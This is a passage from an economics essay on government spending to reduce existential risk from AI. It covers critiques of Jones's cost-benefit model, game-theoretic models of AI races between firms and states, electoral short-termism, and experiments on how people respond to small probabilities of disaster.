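In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari praised Jones for taking on an important question without waiting for data, but doubted several of the inputs. The risk figures come largely from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers depend on how the questions are framed and which dangers come easily to mind.

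Jones's random runs account for only part of this uncertainty, because he also chose the ranges. When he raised the maximum risk to 10%, the average best share rose from 8.1% to 20.7%. The best share was zero in a third of the runs, but this doesn't mean that spending nothing has a one-in-three chance of being wise, because a government has to choose a budget before it knows which run's assumptions are correct. Averaged over Jones's ranges, the first dollar of safety spending would be worth about six dollars, so a government that shared his uncertainty should spend something.

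Lashkari also raised the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means preparing for the worst when nobody knows the odds. This justifies more spending if only the size of the risk is in doubt, but gives no reason to spend if the worst case is that the danger is large and nothing would reduce it.

The more damaging objection is that efforts to reduce the risk may not work. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of extinction, and Jones's values for φ and ξ are guesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that pragmatic, cost-effective efforts would lower the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by 2030 from 17% to 9%. "Catastrophic" presumably includes outcomes much less severe than extinction, since the experts gave all 24 risks in the survey at least a 5% chance of causing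 a catastrophe even after such efforts. Still, they expected the risk from misaligned AI to fall by nearly half, while Jones's baseline spending removes only a third.

Lashkari also asked whether safety spending can be separated from decisions about how fast to develop AI, because most proposals for reducing the danger would affect both. Gan (2026) partly answers this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's model, an AI company devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can increase safety's share by taking computing power from customers, which leaves the pace of progress unchanged, or from capability research, which slows it.

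Taking it from customers, mostly early on, deprives them of about two months' worth of services over 18 months. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% in a more dangerous version of the scenario. Those reductions depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, so they don't establish whether the approach works. Unlike Jones's x, though, the spending here has a specified use.

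### Whether extinction is the sum of individual deaths

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing this risk, but questioned whether values derived from small, separate risks, such as those of driving, apply to it. Jones has to assume that the loss of everyone is equal to the sum of the losses of each person. He also relies on cases where the people who pay for protection get most of the benefit, whereas one country's work to prevent extinction also protects every other country.

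Studies often ask what people would pay to reduce their chance of death by 0.01 percentage points, and Shulman and Thornley's measures would reduce each American's by about 0.055 points. Extrapolating between risk changes of these sizes is less of a leap than extrapolating from deaths that happen separately to deaths that happen all at once. Many people think a 10% chance that everybody dies is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though both give each person the same chance of dying. Growiec and Prettner's point that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction gives one reason for this. If that's right, adding up individual lives undervalues preventing extinction, and Jones's figures are too low.

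Actual government spending suggests a much lower value for preventing extinction. Chevalier examined American spending on asteroid defence, which could also prevent extinction and also protects other countries. She generously put the cost at $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the danger. On those figures, the United States paid about $0.75 million for each American life it could expect to save over ten years, a tenth of the value that Jones used for lives ten years ahead. With that lower value in Jones's baseline model, the optimal spending on AI safety is zero.

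The United States could value lives highly and still have paid little per life, if it found a bargain and further spending would have bought much less. Chevalier's figure assumes that returns wouldn't have fallen like this, and she acknowledged that dropping this assumption would raise the implied value of a life. Her estimate also describes what a government did, so it can't show that the decision was right. If the low figure is accurate, it is evidence that the state placed a low value on lives, and one explanation she offered is the public's poor grasp of small probabilities. She also noted that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, which makes it hard to blame the low spending on public indifference.

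### Accepting the risk for the sake of the benefits

A government might also accept the danger because it wants AI's potential benefits. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on μ in the Ramsey rule, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With μ close to 1, a risk of up to 35% is acceptable. The limit falls to 4.9% when μ is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more wealth and would lose everything by dying. At 1.25, the value that Freeman and Groom recommended to the British Treasury, Jones's formula gives a limit of about 17%.

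Longer lives matter much more than extra wealth when μ is 2 or 3. If AI also halved death rates, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the limits would rise to 29% and 26.5%. A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore accept a substantial risk of extinction without undervaluing that risk.

These limits apply to a choice between accepting AI with its risk and never having it. They leave out the options of waiting or paying for safety. Someone willing to accept a 4.9% risk would still prefer a 3% risk. AI's benefits strengthen the case for safety spending, because they make survival more valuable. The objection is stronger against slowing AI down, because delay would postpone cures as well as dangers.

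Growiec and Prettner (2025) were more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They allowed for extinction long after AI systems take over important decisions, and found that a planner acting for humanity, with realistic aversion to risk, might prefer not to build such systems if the danger couldn't be eliminated. With assumptions more favourable to growth, the planner would accept some risk but still pay a great deal to reduce it.

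In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), once the market is large enough, companies race to build AI with human-level general abilities even though they expect to lose on average. AI companies' decision to press ahead therefore doesn't show that the risk is worth taking.

### Where neglect can enter an official appraisal

An American official who followed the written rules would value each life at around $10 million and discount at up to 7%. Combined with a 1% risk and Jones's middling assumption about what money can achieve, those figures would justify a budget far larger than anything governments now spend on AI safety. Official methods, applied as written, therefore wouldn't produce neglect. If there is neglect, it must come from officials skipping the appraisal or from what they put into it. An official can arrive at a budget of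 zero by leaving out extinction as too speculative, by assuming that no measure works, or by valuing lives at a tenth of the usual figure. The first is the rounding to zero described earlier. The second may be an honest judgement, but it needs evidence, and so far there is little for or against it.

Even a politician who accepts the economics may not be able to act on it. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a University of Tasmania lecture published by the Australian Treasury, a serving minister endorsed Jones's reasoning and said that extinction risk deserves serious attention even without "heroic ethical assumptions". He said societies spend so little on reducing this risk partly because the costs of prevention are immediate and fall on particular groups, while the benefits come later and are spread across everyone.

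## Models of leaders with short terms and rivals to beat

A leader can accept every figure in an economist's appraisal and still have nothing to gain by acting on it. Political economists have modelled leaders who must please voters, and their results suggest why the political weight in the decision rule might be small. Game theorists have modelled states and companies in a race, where prevention means losing ground to a competitor. The decision rule does not yet include this disadvantage.

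### Why rational voters may get too little prevention

William Nordhaus published an early model of electoral short-sightedness in 1975. Its leaders care only about staying in office. They can lower unemployment now, but doing so raises inflation later, and voters judge them on recent results. So they stimulate the economy before each election and fight inflation just after it. Nordhaus (1989) wrote that because voters look backwards, the political system has a short time horizon and ends up with high inflation.

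These voters fall for the same trick at every election, which is implausible because people can learn from past elections. In *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, Bonfiglioli and Gancia assumed instead that voters know exactly what politicians are doing, and found that leaders still invest too little in the future.

Suppose a government has 100 units of money, and voters expect it to put 1 into prevention and 99 into services. They can't see the split or how able their leader is, only how good the services are. If services are worth 99, voters conclude that the leader is average. A leader who puts 3 into prevention delivers services worth 97 and looks less able than average. It wouldn't help if voters expected 3, because the leader could then cut prevention to 1 and look unusually able. So the leader spends 1 on prevention, as voters expected. Voters are right about the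 split, but a leader who spent more on prevention would still risk losing office.

The bias is weaker when results are noisy. If services vary by 10 from year to year because of the economy, a difference of 2 hardly affects the vote. A one-term limit removes the motive, but it also gives leaders less reason to work hard and stops voters from keeping the good ones. Under this model, an American president would invest more in prevention in a second term than in a first.

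A government can publish its AI safety budget, so hidden spending may not be the main difficulty. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty 2019), the difficulty is instead that voters don't know the politician's motives. Fully rational voters are certain that incumbents spend less on preventing disasters than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

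That seems perverse, but it makes sense if generous spending looks suspicious. Some politicians may like flood defences because of who gets the contracts. A voter who sees an unusually large prevention budget then has some reason to suspect the incumbent of this, and can't settle the matter by waiting for a flood that may never come. AI safety spending could arouse the same suspicion, since some of the money would probably go to the AI industry. (Real voters may be kinder to prevention than this: American election returns suggest that they reward relief and not preparedness, but *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for prevention in surveys.)

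According to *Learning about voter rationality* (2023), disasters can change how even rational people vote, because they reveal new information about incumbents. A flood shows whether the levees were adequate, so a leader who expects one before the next election has a reason to prepare. Voters could not judge a leader after human extinction, but smaller AI accidents might give them a chance to do so.

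None of this applies directly to China, where leaders don't face competitive elections. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three people who had run 43 role-playing games about an AI race between the United States and China. They reported that in the games, elections disrupted long-term American strategy on catastrophic risk, while China was generally more consistent. This is weak evidence, because the players were acting out their own ideas of how the two governments behave.

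### A race in which safety costs speed

A race to build AI can make leaders careless even without pressure from voters. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

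Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, they consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it might have won anyway and its AI is now less safe. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss are equal, which happens at

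s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas with μ = 1, so that skill and corner-cutting matter about equally.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
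| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra rivals usually raise the risk of catastrophe. A team in a crowded field will probably lose no matter what it does, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness. The exception is when skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own skill. Then only weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

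*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) found that each company races harder as the number of companies grows, if the industry's total risk at a given research effort stays the same. In its illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, compared with 69 months under the common rule that would be best for all three.

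In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greater when teams know the standings. The leading team then sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Teams that can't see how close the race is have to choose for the average case. Taken literally, this is an argument against Washington and Beijing sharing their progress, but each team in the model chooses only once. A long rivalry between states is closer to the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two companies continuously watch and respond to each other. In that model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

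When the catastrophe is extinction, e matters most. A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as losing the race would have e = 0.1. If two such governments know each other's capabilities, the 67% in the table falls to about 10%.

### Races between states

More recent models give governments a yes-or-no choice. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in a report for the research institute RAND called *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, had two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has only a chance x of being first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a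 cost c from the added danger. Each will accelerate, whatever the other does, when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If A − B is 100 and x is 0.3, the dilemma holds when c is below 20. Above 20, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration also remains stable, because once one country accelerates, both suffer c anyway and the other gains nothing by staying slow.

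In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled when states would hold back from racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas make a mutual pause stable if each state considers losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At 8.9 times, a state would pause even if its rival raced. These thresholds are for the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they examined. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

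Extinction is plausibly far more than nine times as bad for a population as victory is good, though this may not be true for a politician. Roussel and colleagues acknowledged that America's four-year presidential cycle could favour short-term decisions against the country's interest.

Several other analyses also conclude that restraint is possible. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, began with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other, and found that adding cumulative existential risk could make cooperation possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that states whose priority is survival face a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) added that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

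*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race already under way. In the model, a catastrophe ruins both countries, whichever one causes it. When a country compares deploying its AI now with waiting, the loss from catastrophe is the same either way and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter either country from deploying, however patient it is.

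The cancellation works only if waiting leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. That's a fair assumption if the rival is about to deploy something equally unsafe. If one country's restraint lowers the total danger even partly, perhaps because the rival slows down too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading company has moved ahead of safety research, and when the hazard is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. They also found that a lower discount rate favours restraint. A leader who cares only about the next few years resembles a player with a very high discount rate, so on this model short terms make racing more likely. (Their players are companies, but they think the results might apply to the United States and China.)

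Even an agreed pause may not last long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, pointed out that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In the paper's example, a lagging country needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it cheats at the start of the pause, and less than six if it cheats two years in. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring is half as expensive. A president could sign it and see it become unstable before the next election.

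### A gain this term against a danger every year

The effects of elections and rivals are easier to see in one example. Suppose racing ahead would bring a leader a strategic gain within the current four-year term, such as a military lead, worth as much to them as half a year of ordinary life. It would also add a constant yearly chance h of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If the leader counts the next T years, the expected number of years lost is

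Σ [1 − (1 − h)^t], for t from 1 to T

because year t is lost if the catastrophe has happened by the end of it. For small h this is roughly h × T²/2, so doubling the horizon makes the danger look about four times as large.

| Added chance of catastrophe per year | Years lost, counting 4 years | Counting 8 years | Counting 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 4.2 |
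| 5% | 0.48 | 1.6 | 15.1 |

A leader who counts only four years in office would race in every row and stop only if the added risk passed about 5.3% a year, or nearly 20% over the term. A leader who counts 30 remaining years of life would stop at about 0.11% a year, one fiftieth as much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this example, a short horizon is enough to produce that tolerance, even when the gain from racing is modest.

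The difference is this large partly because the gain comes only once. At 1% a year, the 30-year leader needs a one-off gain 43 times as large as the four-year leader's. If racing instead made every later year better, the four-year leader would need a 2.5% improvement and the 30-year leader a 16% improvement, which is only about six times as much.

A rival can make the far-sighted leader race too. Suppose the total danger is 1% a year, but the rival will race regardless, so holding back would remove only a tenth of that danger. The 30-year leader then loses about 0.4 years by racing, which is less than the half-year gain, and the four-year leader loses about four days.

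### Leaders would die too

The 30-year leader in the example counts only their own life. Leaders can leave public debt to their successors, but former presidents would die in an extinction along with everyone else. Self-interest should therefore make leaders look well beyond the next election, which is a serious objection to the electoral explanation.

Wanting to live gives old leaders a less reliable reason to wait. Someone who expects to live another ten years would lose 0.53 years on average at a risk of 1% a year, barely more than the gain. Personal survival also matters less for catastrophes short of extinction. If a tenth of humanity died, most leaders would probably survive, and a permanent loss of human control might not kill them either. And if Tan is right that the rival would bring about the same catastrophe anyway, wanting to live is no reason to wait.

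A leader also has little personal stake in a measure that removes only a little risk. The testing programme in the earlier example cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, which is worth about 11 days of life to someone with 30 years to live. Suppose supporting the programme lowers the leader's chance of a second term by one percentage point, and the leader finds a year in office twice as good as a year out of it. The expected loss is worth about 15 days, so the leader drops the programme. Fear of death is therefore a weak reason to fight for a programme like this one, though it is a good reason not to start a race that adds 5% a year to the risk of extinction.

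### If the danger comes within a term or two

Most of the harm from this year's carbon emissions will come long after today's leaders have left office. An AI catastrophe could come much sooner. The experts surveyed earlier saw a 17% chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by 2030 without special efforts. Gan's scenario, which borrows its main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a 75% chance of catastrophe within an 18-month period of full-speed development. A leader who expected that period to begin soon after taking office wouldn't need to think far ahead to take the risk seriously.

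The Forecasting Research Institute's panel spreads the danger over a much longer time. Even assuming fast AI progress, it places only one of the ten percentage points of risk by 2100 before the end of 2030. If the risk is spread evenly within each period, a leader who looks eight years ahead would count less than a fifth of it. A leader with a short horizon probably overlooks less of the danger from AI than of the damage from climate change, but on the panel's figures still overlooks most of it.

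Short timelines also bring the gains forward. In Gan's scenario, AI gets halfway to superhuman science in the first 15 months, while three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A president with an election in month 15 could campaign on the progress while most of the danger was still ahead. Gan's common rule would slow companies from 18 months to 69, which could move the end of the process past the next election.

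In a version of the RAND model that runs over many rounds, the two countries earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. The condition for restraint in the simplest case is

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c] < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. C is a country's return in that round if both keep to the normal pace, and F is its return if it alone accelerates. When AGI is close, p is low and the second bracket counts for more. If the advantage from accelerating exceeds c, that bracket is positive and restraint becomes harder. If c is larger, restraint becomes easier. A near date for AGI therefore helps only if governments already consider the danger greater than the prize, and many official AI strategies speak of a race to win.

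### No credit for a disaster that didn't happen

A leader who expected a catastrophe before the next election, and wanted to survive it, would still have trouble getting credit for preventing it. The drawbacks of prevention, such as taxes, delayed products or a shrinking lead over China, are certain and visible to voters, while the benefit, if it comes, is the absence of a catastrophe, which is harder for them to see.

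If the whole 5% risk falls within one term, the chance of getting through that term without a catastrophe is 95.1% with the testing programme and 95% without it. A voter who initially thought the programme equally likely to work or do nothing should raise the chance that it worked from 50% to 50.03% after a term without a catastrophe. If the programme had promised to halve the risk, the figure would still be only 50.6%. Leaders who want credit need other evidence to show voters, such as a dangerous system that inspectors caught before its release.

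## Experiments on how people treat small chances of disaster

Voters don't credit a leader for removing a danger they never thought was real, and the leader may not think it real either. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to small chances of harm. Some subjects pay nothing to avoid a rare loss, while others pay far too much, as Cass Sunstein's theory of probability neglect predicts.

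### Shocks and arsenic

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Different people saw different probabilities and stated what they would pay to avoid taking part. For the penalty, the median was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, the medians at the same probabilities were $7 and $10.

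People would pay less to avoid a near-certain shock than a near-certain loss of $20, but they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as a 1% chance of the loss. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one is worth about 10 cents. The median answer was $7, which is 70 times that. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, treated this as the clearest confirmation of his view that strong emotions keep people from thinking about probability.

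Nobody faced a shock, though, and a companion experiment did not replicate. In it, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. Psychologists later repeated the choice with 7,218 people, and 51% chose the kiss when the prize was certain, compared with 47% when the chance was 1%, a small difference in the opposite direction. They didn't repeat the shock experiment, so its result may still be right. Makani and colleagues (2024) list several other laboratory studies in which emotionally charged outcomes, such as the side effects of a drug, led to worse decisions than neutral ones.

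Sunstein ran his own test with 83 law students at the University of Chicago. He asked what they would pay to remove enough arsenic from their drinking water to eliminate a cancer risk. The risk was one in a million for some and one in 100,000 for others, and some read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reported a repeat of the test at Harvard Law School. The table gives the average payments.

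| School and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

Only the Harvard students who read the vivid description paid nearly the same for a tenfold difference in risk, and the smallest group there had 13 people. At Chicago the vivid wording seemed to weaken the effect of probability, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The more reliable finding is that no group's payments rose close to tenfold, even with the plain description. Every average was also high. If the cancer is fatal, paying $194 to remove a risk of one in 100,000 values a life at $19 million, and paying $211 to remove a risk of one in a million values it at $211 million. American agencies value a life at about $10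 million.

People can ignore differences in probability even without strong emotion. Sunstein describes a study in which the economist Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues found that people offered about the same premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these numbers, which means little on its own. But seeing two numbers together doesn't solve the problem. When Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues asked about serious road injuries, people would pay only 20% more for a cut in risk three times as large.

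A payment that ignores probability is too high for tiny risks and too low for large ones. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-40,000 chance of death is worth $250. Someone who would pay $250 whatever the risk pays 25 times too much when it is one in a million, and only a twenty-fifth of the right amount when it is one in 1,600. Experiments on probability neglect mostly find overreaction because they mostly use tiny risks. The same insensitivity could lead people to spend too little on a danger with a probability of several percent.

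### People who pay nothing

Insurance experiments more often use real money, and the subjects can refuse to buy. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid for cover against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. McClelland and colleagues then raised the loss to $40, and 50 rounds of bidding didn't remove the split.

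Some people neglect small probabilities even when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities of loss, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the odds vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. If officials behaved like these subjects, uncertainty about the probability of AI catastrophe would increase spending on prevention.

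One explanation for the zeros is that people disregard any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses*, an early study, offers this as a reason people would rather insure against likely small losses than unlikely large ones. Sunstein cites an extreme case, an experiment in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying on a single car trip is 0.00000025. Over 50,000 trips, that chance adds up to more than 1%.

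Presenting the risk over a longer period might therefore help. In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) thought this could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but they were unsure whether the effect lasts, because people sometimes ignore the odds they have read.

Paying nothing for insurance against a rare loss isn't always a mistake. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, point out that learning about the loss and the insurance takes time and effort, so a sensible person may not bother. Sunstein similarly excuses individuals who ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but not regulators. In a country of 200 million people, that risk means 400 deaths. A government also has the resources to investigate dangers that a household can't, so the effort involved is a much weaker excuse for a finance ministry.

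### Why the same risk can produce either error

Whether people read the odds or learn them from experience makes a large difference. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is mainly about odds that people read. According to the theory, people act as if each probability p were a different number, w(p). In the 1992 version,

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

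with γ at about 0.69 for losses. A 0.1% chance of a loss then counts as 0.8%, a 1% chance as 4% and a 5% chance as 11%. The theory has good support in general. Researchers put Kahneman and Tversky's original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries, and IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that they found the same tendencies on 16 of 17 questions.

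Under this formula, removing a 0.1% risk entirely is worth about six times as much as cutting a 5% risk to 4.9%, although both lower the probability by one in a thousand. Measures against AI catastrophe nearly always make the second kind of cut, because nobody can promise to eliminate the danger. But the formula still gives the cut from 5% to 4.9% about 1.4 times its true weight, so it doesn't predict neglect. It also applies only if people pay attention to the probability, and Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people may ignore very unlikely events.

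People who learn about a risk by living with it tend to give rare events too little weight, largely because most of them never experience one. A house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding has a 74% chance of staying dry for 30 years, so most owners would conclude from experience that there is no risk. The minority who are flooded learn that the risk is real. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. No one alive has lived through a human extinction, so experience can never correct the impression that we are safe from it.

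Feelings about a danger also matter, separately from beliefs about how likely it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgement of it. In experiments where people waited for a possible electric shock, their bodily arousal depended on the shock's intensity but not its probability. A vivid word such as "terrorism" can also change how much people value protection. People offered more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause of death.

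Blame has a similar effect. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which people blame on somebody, with reactions to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. When the two risks were equally large, people saw the waste as a much greater threat and were much more willing to act. Outrage at having someone to blame had almost as large an effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. AI catastrophe resembles nuclear waste because identifiable companies would be responsible. These results suggest that if the public came to picture such a catastrophe clearly, people would be more likely to respond with fear than with indifference.

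### How people respond to stated chances of AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe has no precedent, and critics of the estimates say nobody specifies how it would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the main survey of AI researchers and later regretted it, partly because the questions named no mechanism. People have trouble picturing a disaster without a mechanism. The experiments therefore suggest that many people will treat the risk as zero until an incident makes it vivid, and the insurance data suggest that their concern would then fade.

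Yet many expert estimates are well above the level at which subjects start bidding zero, so someone who believed them would have little reason to round them to zero. McClelland and colleagues found the split at 1% but not at the higher probabilities they tested, and the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave 5%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents in a 2023 survey of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task.

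People can still treat the risk as zero if they divide it into small pieces. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 is about 0.14% a year, and the testing programme in the earlier example removes 0.1 percentage points. A minister who asks only about this year's risk, or about the effect of one programme, will hear a number in the range where many people pay nothing. People can also treat the risk as zero by choosing which expert to believe. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the probability at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

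Two Australian surveys show that it matters a lot whether people are given a number. In October 2025 the polling company Roy Morgan asked 3,543 adults whether AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, and 25% said yes and 75% said no (*Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves*, 2025). Some of those who said no may have meant that the risk was too small to mention. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey that gave 933 Australians probabilities. In that survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay.

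Half of the people in Noetel's survey also refused to accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for a solution to climate change and 20 extra years of life. For someone who would otherwise live another 40 years, the 20 extra years far outweigh a 1% chance of immediate death, which takes away about 0.6 years on average. People who refuse may care about humanity's survival beyond their own, which would be reasonable, or they may be reacting to the word "catastrophe" and ignoring the 1%. An experiment like the arsenic one could help distinguish these explanations if it told some people the risk was 1% and others 0.1%. The respondents also gave up nothing by answering, so the 80% is a poor guide to how many would vote for a delay that cost them money.

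A third possibility is that people accept the probability and still put other problems first. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of how 2,147 people in the United States and China viewed extinction from any cause. The median American put its probability this century at 5%. Participants thought that preventing it deserved far more resources than it gets, but that the chance would have to be around 30% before it became society's highest priority. Reasoned arguments did little to change this ranking. These answers fit crowding out better than rounding 5% to zero, because participants saw extinction as one of several important problems.

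It isn't clear how much such numbers mean to the people who give them. In a poll of about 570 Americans, AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* found a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24% for the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. People gave much lower figures when they chose from ranges on buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Each person then read one of eleven arguments, and the third most compelling by their ratings was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The poll was informal, but these results are a good reason not to treat estimates from the public as considered forecasts.

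The argument that cited expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. It gave 5% as an example of what experts think, and a reader commenting on the poll pointed out that anyone who had started higher would naturally move down towards it. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control did best. That fits Sunstein's advice that a government trying to raise concern about a real danger should describe the worst case and not dwell on statistics.

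A talk can also change people's minds without any disaster. After about an hour of argument and discussion, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* raised its average estimate of the risk from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The researchers measured this immediately afterwards, in an audience that was already worried, so the result is weak evidence of lasting effects on the public. Research of this kind is still limited, and ORI's *The End of the World*, a project on public views of extinction that began in May 2025, describes the existing literature as scanty.

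### From law students to governments

Hardly any of these experiments tested policymakers. The subjects were mostly students and members of the public, who faced small or imaginary losses and had no help with the arithmetic. A government has analysts who can multiply a small probability by a large loss. If they do the calculation and ministers trust it, ordinary people's tendency to ignore probabilities below some threshold needn't affect the decision.

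There is some indirect evidence that officials neglect probability too. Sunstein argued that regulatory agencies may do so just as individuals do, which can lead them to spend too much or ignore real risks. He cites a study in which people making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for information about probabilities. If officials don't ask for it either, having analysts who could provide it won't help.

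American law offers a partial check, mainly against overreaction. In a 1980 workplace safety case, a plurality of the Supreme Court held that the regulator had to show a "significant" risk before it could act. An agency that regulates a trivial danger can therefore lose in court, but the requirement doesn't make an agency act on a serious danger whose probability it has treated as zero.

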